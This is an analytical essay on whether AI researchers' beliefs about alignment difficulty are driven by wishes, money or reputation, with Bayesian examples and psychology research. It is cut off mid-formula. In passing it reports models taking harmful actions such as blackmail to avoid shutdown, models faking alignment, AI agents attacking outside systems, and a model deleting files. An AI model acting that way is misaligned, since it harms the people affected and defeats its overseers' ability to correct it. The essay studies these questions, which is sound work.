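# Motivated beliefs about how hard AI alignment is

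## What does it mean to say that a belief about alignment difficulty is motivated?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition. The magazine TIME gives the example of a chief executive who asks a chatbot how to maximise her company's profits. She could probably tell whether advice from GPT-4, a model from 2023, would bankrupt her, but she might not be able to tell with a much stronger model.

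Researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment will be, and many of them have a stake in the answer. Some accuse the other side of believing what suits them. Judging that accusation requires knowing what people are forecasting, how far apart their forecasts are, and what would count as a motive distorting a forecast.

### A scale for difficulty

Alignment difficulty means how much work, time and insight it would take to align AI systems far more capable than today's. People in the field often discuss it using a graph that Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted on Twitter. Its scale is labelled Trivial, Steam Engine, Apollo, P vs. NP, and Impossible. Steam engines became safe through a long period of engineering, during which many exploded. Landing people on the Moon took an enormous government programme. P vs. NP is a computer science question that has been open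 for about 55 years (roughly, whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve).

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, reproduces the graph and gives his own position. If the only job left is to train away easily detected bad behaviour, he thinks the problem is in the Trivial or Steam Engine range and expects developers to cope. But he thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still very possible. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P vs. NP, though he says the truth could be close to that.

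It isn't obvious what the scale measures. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a later post on the same graph, tries counting labour, with rough estimates that its author got from language models. Making steam engines safe comes out at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo at about 3.5 million. P vs. NP has so far absorbed only 3,000 to 6,000. I wouldn't be the only reader to find these numbers loose, but the

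 ordering still makes sense: P vs. NP sits to the right of Apollo because money and staff can't easily buy a missing idea. That is why the definition of difficulty has to include insight as well as hours.

A person's wishes could distort their estimate of the risk from AI as well as their view of how hard alignment is, but these are different judgements. A risk estimate, often called "p(doom)" in the field, is a stated probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, argues that an easy problem could still kill everyone, because a developer might get only one attempt at a system smart enough to hide its faults, or might skip the work to beat a competitor. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly thinks the risk depends heavily on how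 hard people try, as he says in Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved*. So a person who thinks the technical problem is only moderately hard can still have a high p(doom) because they distrust the companies.

### How far apart the researchers are

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood, thinks alignment is relatively easy. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* he argues that getting models to follow human intentions "is basically happening", though he says he isn't fully convinced. According to Transformer, he quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. The following month David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

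Jan Leike's position in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is harder to classify. Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in January that he had never been more optimistic. He also wrote that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. He calls alignment an unsolved problem for models whose actions people can't understand.

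Those statements came before the public learned that AI agents from several companies had attacked outside organisations' computer systems. Some later statements are more pessimistic. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than one in ten, as Hindustan Times reported in *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, said the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He said this in lectures published by Christiano and Wiblin (2026) in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had said in December 2025 that safe, aligned AI was possible but would not arrive without regulation. By October 2026 The Information had published *Aligning AI With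 Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, with Russell as the source.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because extinction is a different event from takeover and Christiano's fifty-fifty estimate assumes a reckless policy that he hopes the world will avoid. Still, people who know much the same research have reached very different conclusions, so it is tempting to explain their disagreement by what they want.

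### Motivated reasoning and things that resemble it

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered, mostly without awareness, by what a person would like to conclude. Two kinds of motive can steer it. An outcome motive is a wish that the world be a certain way. For example, a father who wants his children to grow up has a reason to want alignment to be easy. A belief motive is a wish to hold a belief, or to be proved right about it, whatever the world is like. Someone who has warned of disaster for fifteen years might dread the disaster and still find it painful to admit the warnings were wrong. When an outcome motive makes a person judge the hoped-for outcome more likely, psychologists call this desirability bias, or wishful thinking.

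A motivated belief can still be true. A person can believe for bad reasons that alignment is easy and turn out to be right.

Confirmation bias means favouring what one already believes, whether or not one likes it. Suppose a researcher is convinced that alignment is nearly impossible, and wishes it weren't. When a model behaves well in a test, she assumes without checking that it is hiding its real aims. She reaches that conclusion because of her existing belief, which she may have no wish to keep. Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning overlap in practice. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, a post by a former researcher on the brain basis of cognitive biases, treats motivated reasoning as one cause of confirmation bias.

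Over-optimism doesn't have to come from a wish either. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, point out that people can be too hopeful because they lack information or focus too much on themselves. An alignment team might promise a working oversight method in six months because it has planned only for the obstacles it can see. It would make the same mistake on a project it didn't care about.

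A selection effect is a pattern in a group's beliefs that comes from who joined or stayed, without anyone changing their mind. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives the example of a safety-focused AI company. It probably attracts people from one part of the range of opinion, since those who worry less might work for a rival and some who worry more might refuse to work for any such company. A survey of its staff could then show a strong link between employer and belief, even if the job had not changed anyone's forecast.

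Saying something one does not believe is different from holding a motivated belief. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, some critics dismissed the warnings as marketing, according to Hindustan Times. If those critics were right, the executives' private estimates could still be sound. People often conflate this charge with one of self-deception. *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, a 2026 essay on Liron Shapira's newsletter, says that the companies' approach to safety is excellent for "stringing regulators along" and for "talking yourself into being able to sleep at night". The first phrase suggests deceit and the second suggests motivated reasoning. An accusation is not evidence of either, and showing each would require different evidence.

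A researcher may also plan as if alignment were solvable without claiming to have shown that it is. She is conditioning on an assumption, which becomes a motivated belief only if it starts to affect what she expects to happen.

### Why a correlation is not enough

If a survey found that people who want alignment to be easy also expect it to be easy, this would not show that the wish caused the expectation. Krizan and Windschitl explain why, using the example of an election. What voters know about a candidate can shape both whether they like the candidate and whether they expect the candidate to win. The expectation can also cause the preference, as when voters switch to the likely winner.

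Both problems also arise with beliefs about alignment difficulty. Leike reports that one kind of misbehaviour, in which models took harmful actions such as blackmail to avoid being shut down, fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests after fairly simple changes to training. A researcher who watched that happen might become more hopeful about alignment and also decide to stay at an AI company, where she now has a financial stake. Her stake and her hope would be correlated, though neither caused the other. Someone else might instead conclude that alignment is very hard, start campaigning for a pause, and only then acquire a reputation that depends on alignment being hard.

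Asking how much each person knows wouldn't fix this. Krizan and Windschitl stress that a study must also control for *what* they know, and two alignment researchers with equal experience may have seen quite different evidence. Experimenters avoid the problem by assigning people an outcome to want, for instance by paying them if it occurs.

Krizan and Windschitl confine "wishful thinking" to outcomes that the forecaster doesn't expect to influence, like the weather on a wedding day, but alignment researchers expect to influence the outcomes they forecast. If a researcher is hopeful partly because she intends to work hard on the problem, her hope may be a reasonable forecast of her own effort. This matters more for estimates of risk than of difficulty, since working harder doesn't make the problem itself easier.

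### Putting a number on a wish

Odds make the idea of a distorted forecast more exact. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a researcher gives a 20% chance to the claim that methods much like today's will be enough to align far more capable systems, her odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25.

Now a new model does well in an alignment audit. Suppose this result is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She should multiply her odds by that ratio, 2, which is called the Bayes factor. Her new odds are 0.5, a probability of 33%.

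But suppose she badly wants the claim to be true and, without noticing, goes easy on the audit's weak points. The bias factor is the number by which a wish, as distinct from evidence, multiplies the odds. If hers is 1.5, then:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor × bias factor = 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.75

That is a probability of 43%. A colleague who started at the same 20% and saw the same audit, but has a motive to believe that alignment is hard, might have a bias factor of two thirds and end up at 25%. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people with the same evidence could end up 18 percentage points apart without either lying.

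The example also shows why outsiders struggle to spot a motivated belief. A third researcher might have no bias and good technical reasons for giving the audit a Bayes factor of 3. She would also arrive at 43%, so anyone who hears only the final number cannot tell her from the first researcher.

The same bias factor can look large or small depending on a person's starting forecast. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a 50% forecast to 60%, but it raises a 1% forecast only to about 1.5%.

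### Why this question is exposed to motive

The stakes are extremely high. Christiano told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. People who work in the field also have careers, money and friendships at stake.

High stakes matter more when the evidence is indirect, and Hubinger mainly argues that the evidence about alignment is indirect. When a person can read a record of what a model did and see whether it misbehaved, developers can find a fault, fix it and check the fix. That becomes unreliable once a system is smarter than its overseers. He accepts that researchers have already met misaligned models, but says these were easy cases because the models wrote out their bad reasoning openly and invented test scenarios were enough to expose them. He worries most about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, which could reward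 them for seeking power. He thinks developers have barely begun this kind of training.

So people have to interpret the good behaviour of current systems before they can infer anything about future ones, and a wish can influence the interpretation. Garriga-Alonso sees a record of mistakes that developers survived and learned from, while Hubinger sees success on the part of the problem that was never supposed to be hard. Both readings are defensible, and they imply different Bayes factors for the same facts. Christiano says there is no quantitative model or set of similar past cases to consult, so any number for the chance of a takeover is subjective.

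In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert needs long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback. Chess players meet these conditions, but people who make long-range political forecasts mostly don't.

Alignment researchers can learn from results on some of their questions. In 2025, Leike grew nervous about what more reinforcement learning (training by reward) would do to models, and wrote an internal memo about it. Within the year he concluded that the memo "didn't age well". Hubinger once gave a 5–10% chance that training models to predict text would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment, and has since lowered it to 1–5%.

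The main question is how hard it is to align a system far more capable than people, and nobody has practised this because no such system has been available. Feedback may come only once, and too late to use. It may also be unclear, since a model that pretends to be aligned can look just like one that is. Even superforecasters earned their record of unusually accurate tournament forecasts on questions whose answers became known.

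When judgments fail Kahneman and Klein's conditions, they lack one of the things that would normally correct a motivated view, though this doesn't prove that anyone's view is motivated. It also leaves little reason to trust a gut feeling that alignment doesn't look as hard as Apollo, or a gut feeling that it is hopeless. Explicit arguments deserve more trust because other people can check the steps.

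## Who might want alignment to be easy, and who might want it to be hard?

Nearly everyone would rather live in a world where alignment is easy, because people could then have the medicines and wealth that advanced AI might produce without risking their lives. Pessimists can want this too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thinks rushing ahead to smarter-than-human AI will very likely cause human extinction, but its chief executive wrote in a strategy update that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence.

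So outcome motives push almost everyone's forecast towards "easy", though there are some odd exceptions. An AI that reliably does what its owner intends would also do so for a dictator, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the seizure of power with obedient AI among the main dangers ahead. Someone who fears rulers more than out-of-control AI might not welcome the news that alignment is easy. But most people with that fear would presumably still prefer an obedient AI to an uncontrollable one.

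A motive to believe alignment is hard mostly has to come from another source. It could be a belief motive, such as not wanting to retract a public prediction. Or a person may want a policy, such as a halt to AI development, that is easier to justify if alignment is hard. She wants other people to think alignment is hard and needn't want it to be true, though anyone who argues for a conclusion every day may become more convinced of it. The policy motive can also favor "easy", which is a useful belief for someone who dislikes regulation.

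### Motives towards "easy"

Fear of death is probably the most common of these motives. Expecting AI to kill you and your children is unpleasant, and one way to stop expecting it is to decide that alignment is manageable. People avoid frightening information in other settings too. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou cites research showing that many people refuse tests for HIV or for genes that predispose them to certain cancers, even when the test is anonymous and the country has universal health insurance.

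Many people in AI also simply like technology and want to see it built. If alignment is easy, they can soon have what they have been looking forward to.

Money is easier to measure, and the clearest recent figures come from Anthropic. The company listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, valuing it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher that day.

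Anthropic's employees have a large financial stake in the company. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) reports, from the company's filing, that holders of its share options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September. About $73 billion of that had vested, meaning that the holders had served long enough to use the options. The company had about 5,300 employees at the time. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites an estimate that employees' combined stake was worth around $232 billion at the offer price, or roughly $44 million per employee.

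Individual holdings vary widely around that average, and the filing doesn't disclose them. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that 96% of staff have more than $1 million in equity. Sacra, a research firm, counts about 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million, but it includes only vested equity and assumes a lower valuation. The value of an employee's equity depends more on timing than on rank. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, reports a New York Times calculation that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million on average once the options vest. Each of the seven founders has more than $20 billion.

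These fortunes depend on the share price, and only indirectly on alignment. If Anthropic or a government decided that nobody could make the next model safe, and held it back for a year, the price would probably fall. A 10% fall would cost the average employee about $4.4 million on paper, so she has a reason to hope that alignment is easy. She also has a motive to believe it is, even though her private forecast won't affect her pay or the share price, because it is more comfortable to get rich from something she thinks is safe.

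Pledges and share sales make the stake smaller than it looks. Amodei says that all the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff have pledged shares worth billions, which the company will match. Donors give up private gain, but they still have a reason to want a high share price, because their charities will receive more. Non-founders could also sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and can sell up to another 35% after the company's 2026 results. Those who sell the maximum both times will still keep more than half of their shares.

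Equity also affects who leaves. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that very few people left Anthropic, because they could see how fast it was rising and knew what leaving would cost them, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026). Benson is an outsider guessing at other people's reasons, but his guess is plausible. A person who stays partly for the money has a motive to find another reason to think staying is right, and "we are going to solve this" is an attractive one. Loyalty to colleagues would strengthen that motive. The influence of these motives would be hard to separate from a selection effect, since Amodei says the company turns down very talented people who don't fit its culture.

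Alignment researchers, wherever they work, have a professional motive to reject both extremes, because their careers would look wasted if alignment were impossible and nobody would need them if it were trivial. So their work should pull them towards the middle of Olah's scale, around Apollo, where the problem is serious but good people with enough funding can solve it. A company that presents itself as the careful one has a similar motive, because it needs the danger to be large enough to justify caution and small enough to justify building AI. Amodei's stated view fits this motive, though it could still be right. He calls misalignment a real risk that is "not trivial to address" and thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully.

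### How denial can spread through a company

The motives described so far act on one person at a time. Bénabou's article is about groups, and specifically about when one person's wishful thinking makes a colleague's more likely. He designed his mathematical model to exclude the usual explanations. Everyone in it sees the same news, so nobody is copying a better-informed colleague, and nobody gains from doing the same thing as the others.

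A group works on a joint project and receives news that is either good or bad. Each person decides whether to accept the news or ignore it, and then whether to put in effort. At the end each of them receives:

payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

θ is what effort turns out to be worth, which is less after bad news than after good. α is the weight of a person's own effort in their payoff, so 1 − α measures how much their fate depends on everyone else. While they wait for the result, people also enjoy or dread what they expect to happen. This is the reason to ignore bad news: the person feels better in the meantime. The drawback is that they carry on working when they should stop.

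The outcome depends on whether carrying on after bad news does harm, in other words whether θ is then negative. Suppose effort is worth +10 if the project is sound and −10 if it isn't, and everyone started out 80% confident that it was sound. Effort costs 1, and 70% of each person's payoff depends on the others. A unit of expected payoff is worth an extra 0.35 in anticipation. (These numbers are invented, but the results follow from Bénabou's equations, ignoring any cost of self-deception itself.) Now bad news arrives, and one employee has to decide what to do with it:

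| | The others accept the bad news | The others ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| He accepts it | 0 | −9.45 |
| He ignores it | −0.5 | −8.9 |

If the others are realists, the project stops and he loses nothing by knowing the truth. If he ignored it, he would lose 1 in effort and 3 in damage from his own work, and gain only 3.5 in pleasant anticipation, so he accepts the news.

If the others ignore the news, he loses 7 from their work whatever he believes. If he accepts the news, he also loses 2.45 from dreading that loss, for a total of 9.45. If he joins the others in ignoring it, he loses 11 but gains 2.1 from believing, while he waits, that the project is probably fine, so his net loss is 8.9. (He gains 2.1 rather than 3.5 because a man who habitually ignores bad news knows he can't fully trust his own optimism.) He is therefore slightly better off ignoring the news, and so is everyone else in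 the group, although they would all have done far better if they had all accepted it.

Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". A group can settle into either pattern, for some strength of anticipation, when

(1 − q) × (θ after good news − θ after bad news) < (1 − α) × (−θ after bad news)

where q is the initial probability of good news. In the example that is 4 < 7. If only 30% of each person's payoff depended on the others, the right-hand side would be 3, and the same employee would accept the truth whatever his colleagues did. The contagion also disappears if effort remains useful to the group after bad news, as in a sports team that is losing. There, other people's optimism makes the bad news less bad and so easier to accept.

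In a hierarchy, beliefs spread mostly downwards. A worker can lose his job if his manager invests because of false hopes, but the manager loses little if a worker tries too hard, so the worker has much more reason to adopt the manager's attitude than the manager has to adopt the worker's. Bénabou also describes a "curse of Cassandra", in which people value hope so much that nobody wants to listen to a colleague who reminds them of the bad news.

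AI companies closely resemble the organisations that Bénabou considers most at risk. They build a new and complex technology that could bring large profits or disaster, and their members find it hard to leave because they have illiquid shares, specialised skills or a reputation at stake. Resigning wouldn't protect them from the worst outcomes, since they would still live in the same world as the AI. Amodei argues that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. If an employee believes that, concluding that alignment is very hard won't remove the danger. It will only leave her knowing about it, as in the right-hand column of the table.

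Bénabou's model shows how denial could spread at an AI company, not that it has. He wrote that there was no formal study yet of motivated thinking in firms or markets, so he relied on case studies and official inquiries. Some of his better evidence is a study of the 2008 financial crisis by Cheng and colleagues, who found that managers in the mortgage securities business were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the bubble. The managers were risking their own money, which suggests that they believed in what they were selling. In the model, though, realism also spreads from leaders to the people below them, and Anthropic's leader talks about catastrophe in public.

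### Motives towards "hard"

Groups can also persuade themselves that a situation is hopeless. In the abstract of his working paper, Bénabou describes "fatalism and collective resignation" as the counterpart of collective overconfidence. In a footnote to the published article, he considers people who mind disappointment more than they enjoy hope. They have a reason to ignore good news, and a group of them would show what he calls collective "defensive pessimism". He thinks this is less relevant in practice, but it could lead people with no reputation or salary at stake to believe alignment is hard because they don't want to get their hopes up.

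A public prediction creates a stronger commitment. Someone who has told journalists that AI will probably kill everyone can sincerely say she would love to be wrong, but she is probably imagining a world where her argument was reasonable and things went well anyway. It would hurt much more to learn that the argument was poor all along and that a careful person would have noticed ten years ago. So even though she wants to survive, she may resist good news that discredits her argument. Optimists who have staked their reputations have the same problem with bad news.

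Group loyalty matters on this side too. People who worry about AI often work with others who share that worry, so a person who changes her mind may lose friends as well as a job.

People also take pride in facing bad news. MIRI's strategy update warns against piling on optimistic assumptions and "mentally living in a more-optimistic (but not real) world." That is good advice for anyone who fears wishful thinking, but people could take it too far. Someone proud of resisting comfort may start to treat comfort as a sign of error, and then discount an encouraging result partly because she was glad to see it.

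A charity that studies catastrophic risk has to persuade donors that the risk is serious, which gives its staff a financial reason to believe it too. They stand to gain far less than holders of laboratory equity, which can grow 66-fold in two years. But even a modest salary can matter a great deal to someone who has no other income and whose skills fit few other jobs.

Finally, a person might want AI slowed down for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as job losses or the concentration of wealth. The claim that alignment is hard helps her case, whether or not it was her original reason.

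None of this shows which way a particular person's forecast is biased overall. The motives to believe alignment is easy affect nearly everyone, including most of the people who have motives to believe it is hard. A prominent pessimist wants to live and also wants to have been right, and nobody knows which wish influences her estimate more.

### Who makes the accusation, and how the accused reply

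The best-known accusation against pessimists comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in June 2023 that AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". His essay, published on the website of his firm, a16z, was called a manifesto by Guzman (2023) in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*. It borrows an idea that economists use to explain Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" supported the ban because they sincerely believed that alcohol was harmful, while "bootleggers" supported it because they made money from illegal sales. Andreessen thinks that the AI safety movement has both, and that people who draw a salary or grant to spread alarm are probably bootleggers.

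He also calls the movement a cult, which is a claim about group loyalty. He suggests that some AI developers warn about AI to make their own work sound important, and quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

Andreessen admits that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and goes on to discuss the arguments. He answers the extinction argument briefly, saying that AI isn't alive, so it has no goals and won't want to kill anyone. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply on the blog of Point Nine, another investment firm, complains that he psychoanalyses worried people and says almost nothing about the issue itself. Investors have much the same reason as Andreessen to want alignment to be easy, but this reply shows that they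 don't all agree with him. His bootlegger test would also apply to a venture capitalist who argues against regulating technology, as he does.

Amodei's criticism is milder and only partly about motives. In an essay published in January 2026, he tells readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He says that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. In a footnote, he applies the same standard to prophecies of salvation by AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

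Amodei also argues that the case for inevitable catastrophe treats a vague theory about incentives as proof, and that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often neat theories about them fail. He may have a point. But the people who do build these systems every day often own shares in AI companies, so the group he trusts most to judge the question also has some of the largest financial stakes in it. He is open about money elsewhere in the essay, where he writes that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year and that this makes even simple restraints hard to pass.

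Some of the people Amodei criticised replied that he had the argument wrong. Amodei claims that the pessimistic case assumes an AI with one narrow goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, answers that theorists use the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips only because it is simple to explain. He argues that an AI with a hundred different goals would cause the same trouble, because it would need resources for all of them. Readers can check this reply without considering anyone's motives.

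Others returned the accusation. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls "doomerism" a slur, or at least an ad hominem attack. He blames the backlash against safety advocates mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. Harlan Stewart, whom he quotes, thinks the essay under review follows a strategy the AI industry has used for two years, making critics look like cranks without naming them and then demanding that they prove disaster is certain. Mowshowitz also criticises his own side, which group loyalty alone would not explain. He says that the open letter calling for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and that several proposals for regulation set their thresholds too low.

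### People who spoke against their interest

When someone says what suits their interests, listeners learn little, because the person might have said it anyway. A statement against the speaker's interests can be more informative. Suppose 30% of laboratory employees whose own evidence suggests alignment is hard would say so in public, and only 5% of those whose evidence suggests it is easy would publicly call it hard. Hearing an employee say alignment is hard should then multiply the odds that her evidence points that way by 6. If 90% of employees with evidence that alignment is easy would publicly call it easy, and 60% of the other employees would too, hearing that claim should multiply the odds that the speaker's evidence supports it by only 1.5.

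These numbers are made up, and they depend on warnings being a sacrifice for the speaker. If warnings also win admiration, people with weaker evidence will make them too. If that raises the 5% to 15%, the factor drops from 6 to 2. The useful part of Andreessen's point about confessing guilt is that a sacrifice can be real and still earn the speaker status among people whose opinion they care about.

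Hubinger seems a good test of whether financial interest leads people to believe alignment is easy. He put the chance of extinction above one in ten about two months before his employer, Anthropic, listed its shares, and it would be strange to explain that estimate as wishful thinking about his equity. Even Leike, his more hopeful colleague, calls alignment unsolved.

But it isn't clear that such statements harm Anthropic staff much. Their employer was founded on worry about AI safety, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says similar things, so an employee who says that alignment is hard may be agreeing with her boss. Nor do the warnings seem to have put investors off. Amodei points out that the company's valuation grew more than sixfold in the year it spent arguing for AI regulation and export controls. In November investors paid $83 a share, when the company had been aiming for $70 to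 $78.

The executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026 raise a similar problem. A company loses less if its rivals have to slow down too, so its leader can call for a general slowdown without offering to slow down alone. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei went further and promised to pace training for as long as safety requires, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026). Keeping this promise will cost Anthropic money only if it has to hold back a profitable model. Doing so would be better evidence of what its leaders believe.

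Resigning before one's equity vests costs more than giving an interview. About $46 billion of the option gains at Anthropic had not vested at the end of September, which would come to nearly $9 million per employee if staff held equal shares. Someone who gives up that much is very unlikely to have a financial motive. But she might be leaving because she distrusts the management or is exhausted, and neither would be much evidence about how hard alignment is. Losing unvested shares also makes less difference to the life of someone who already has $50 million in vested shares than to someone who has none. And the public hears more about employees who leave with a warning than about those who saw the same evidence and stayed.

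People have also made statements against their own interest in the other direction. When Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job, he gave up the kind of salary that is supposed to keep people pessimistic. Dalrymple had a high extinction estimate to defend, but he cut it sharply. Both men moved against a belief motive, but towards the conclusion that almost everyone would like to be true, so an outcome motive could have influenced them.

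MIRI's early history is harder to explain by motives. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and its original aim was to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky first looked into the alignment problem, he concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation switched to working on alignment.

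Nearly every motive he had at the time was a reason not to worry about alignment. He wanted the technology, he had started an organisation based on his earlier belief, and there was no established AI safety profession to reward him for changing his mind. As far as one case can show, a person can come to worry about alignment against his own wishes. However, this is MIRI's own account, and a conversion story is flattering to tell. The new belief also made the group's work more important, since it was now trying to prevent a disaster.

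When Yudkowsky changed his mind, he concluded only that a smart AI would not automatically be good. That is compatible with alignment being an Apollo-sized problem, or even a steam engine. MIRI went on to do alignment research for well over a decade. Its much darker view, that technical work is very unlikely to succeed in time, became its public position after its own research had disappointed it. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its leader, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". This was a statement against interest, and few charities tell their donors such a thing. But the failure had several possible explanations, including that the problem is extraordinarily hard and that MIRI chose a poor approach. A proud researcher would find the first of these easier to accept.

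By the time of the strategy update, MIRI had made policy and communications its priority, and its pessimism about technical work supported that choice. The update says that MIRI should drop an old belief if it turns out to be wrong, and it includes a dissent from a colleague, Lisa Thiergart, who wanted more emphasis on research. Those are good signs about how the organisation handles disagreement. Still, Yudkowsky's reversal in 2003 doesn't guarantee that his beliefs are unbiased after two decades of defending the new position in public.

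## How does a wish get into a forecast?

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in a 1990 article, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, that people who want to reach a conclusion still try to build a case that would satisfy a neutral observer, and give the conclusion up if they can't. An alignment researcher who has just watched a model delete her files would struggle to believe that alignment is trivial. She would find it much easier if the model had passed an audit, even one she half suspected was too lenient.

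A wish can only affect a forecast through the ordinary steps of reasoning. It can affect how a person frames the question, what she reads, how carefully she checks it, what she remembers, and when she decides she has thought enough. Honest people can disagree about how to handle each step, so a wish can influence her choices without anyone noticing.

### The stages

Framing is the first stage and the hardest to measure. Someone who asks what would have to go wrong for AI to kill everyone will think of different things from someone who asks what would have to go right for people to survive. Seth Herd, who wrote *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, looked for experiments that would measure the size of this effect and found none close enough to use.

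Reading choices are easier to study. Researchers typically ask people for their views on a topic, then let them choose what to read from a list of article titles. In 2009 Hart and colleagues pooled many such studies. According to Herd, they found an odds ratio of 1.92 in favour of material that matched the reader's views, or nearly two supporting articles for every opposing one.

That result mostly concerns confirmation bias, since a pessimist who would love to be wrong may still click on the pessimistic article. But wishes can also affect how people search. Dawson and colleagues (2002) asked people to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 15% looked properly for evidence against the rule in the ordinary case, compared with about half when the rule implied that they might die early or that an insulting stereotype about them was true. Wanting the rule to be false made these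 people reason better, because it gave them a reason to look for the flaw. A frightened alignment researcher might likewise check every pessimistic argument carefully and accept the hopeful ones with less scrutiny.

People also judge evidence more favorably when they like its conclusion. Herd puts the usual difference at 8–16%, for example a rating of 4 instead of 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Taber and Lodge (2006) found a much larger gap of 30–40% among students who had strong political views and knew a lot about politics, even though the researchers had told them to set their feelings aside.

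Taber and Lodge also asked the students to write down their thoughts. The most committed and knowledgeable ones spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disliked, about 22 seconds on average, and used most of the extra time to attack them. They had six or more hostile thoughts about each of these arguments, but averaged only about half a thought per argument that helped the other side and about half a thought that criticised their own. Looking harder at a surprising claim than at a familiar one can be reasonable, but that doesn't explain why they barely criticised their own side.

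Herd concludes from the wider literature that knowledge and intelligence usually don't change the size of the bias much, because they help people defend their mistakes as well as find them.

The evidence on memory is weaker. In some studies people remember arguments that support their views about 10% better, while in others there is no difference or they remember opposing arguments better. These studies usually use cues to prompt recall, whereas someone thinking about alignment on their own has to rely on whatever comes to mind. Herd suspects that this is often the other side's most irritating argument rather than its best one.

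Memory can also make people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a hopeful researcher reads an article that should lower her odds that alignment is easy by a fifth. It reminds her of her favourite argument for optimism, which she already took into account years ago, and she feels reassured enough to then raise her odds by a quarter. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, she ends up where she started. She could read ten such articles, feel that she had considered each one seriously, and still have the same odds.

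The last stage is deciding when to end the inquiry. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it "motivated stopping" when someone stops because she likes the current answer, and "motivated continuation" when she keeps going because she doesn't. The students who spent longer on unwelcome arguments were doing something like motivated continuation.

Choosing when to stop reading can make a researcher more likely to end up optimistic, even if she updates correctly on everything she reads. Suppose she starts at 50% that alignment is easy and plans to read up to three reports, each of which should either double her odds or halve them. If she stops as soon as she is above 50%, she has a 61% chance of finishing above 50%. If she always read all three, the chance would be 50%.

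However, her average forecast across all the ways the reports could turn out is still exactly 50%. She finishes as a mild optimist more often, but when the news stays bad she finishes as a strong pessimist. So if a hundred people like her each read different reports, a survey would find about 61 optimists, even though the evidence favoured neither side and nobody misjudged what they read. Stopping does more damage when her reading is also biased. If she opens the reports with hopeful titles first and takes them as a fair sample, she'll rarely get to the others.

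### How strong is the pull?

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, skips the stages and gives a formula for their overall effect. He calls each way the world might be a state, and writes:

biased probability of a state ∝ unbiased probability × e^(ψ × payoff)

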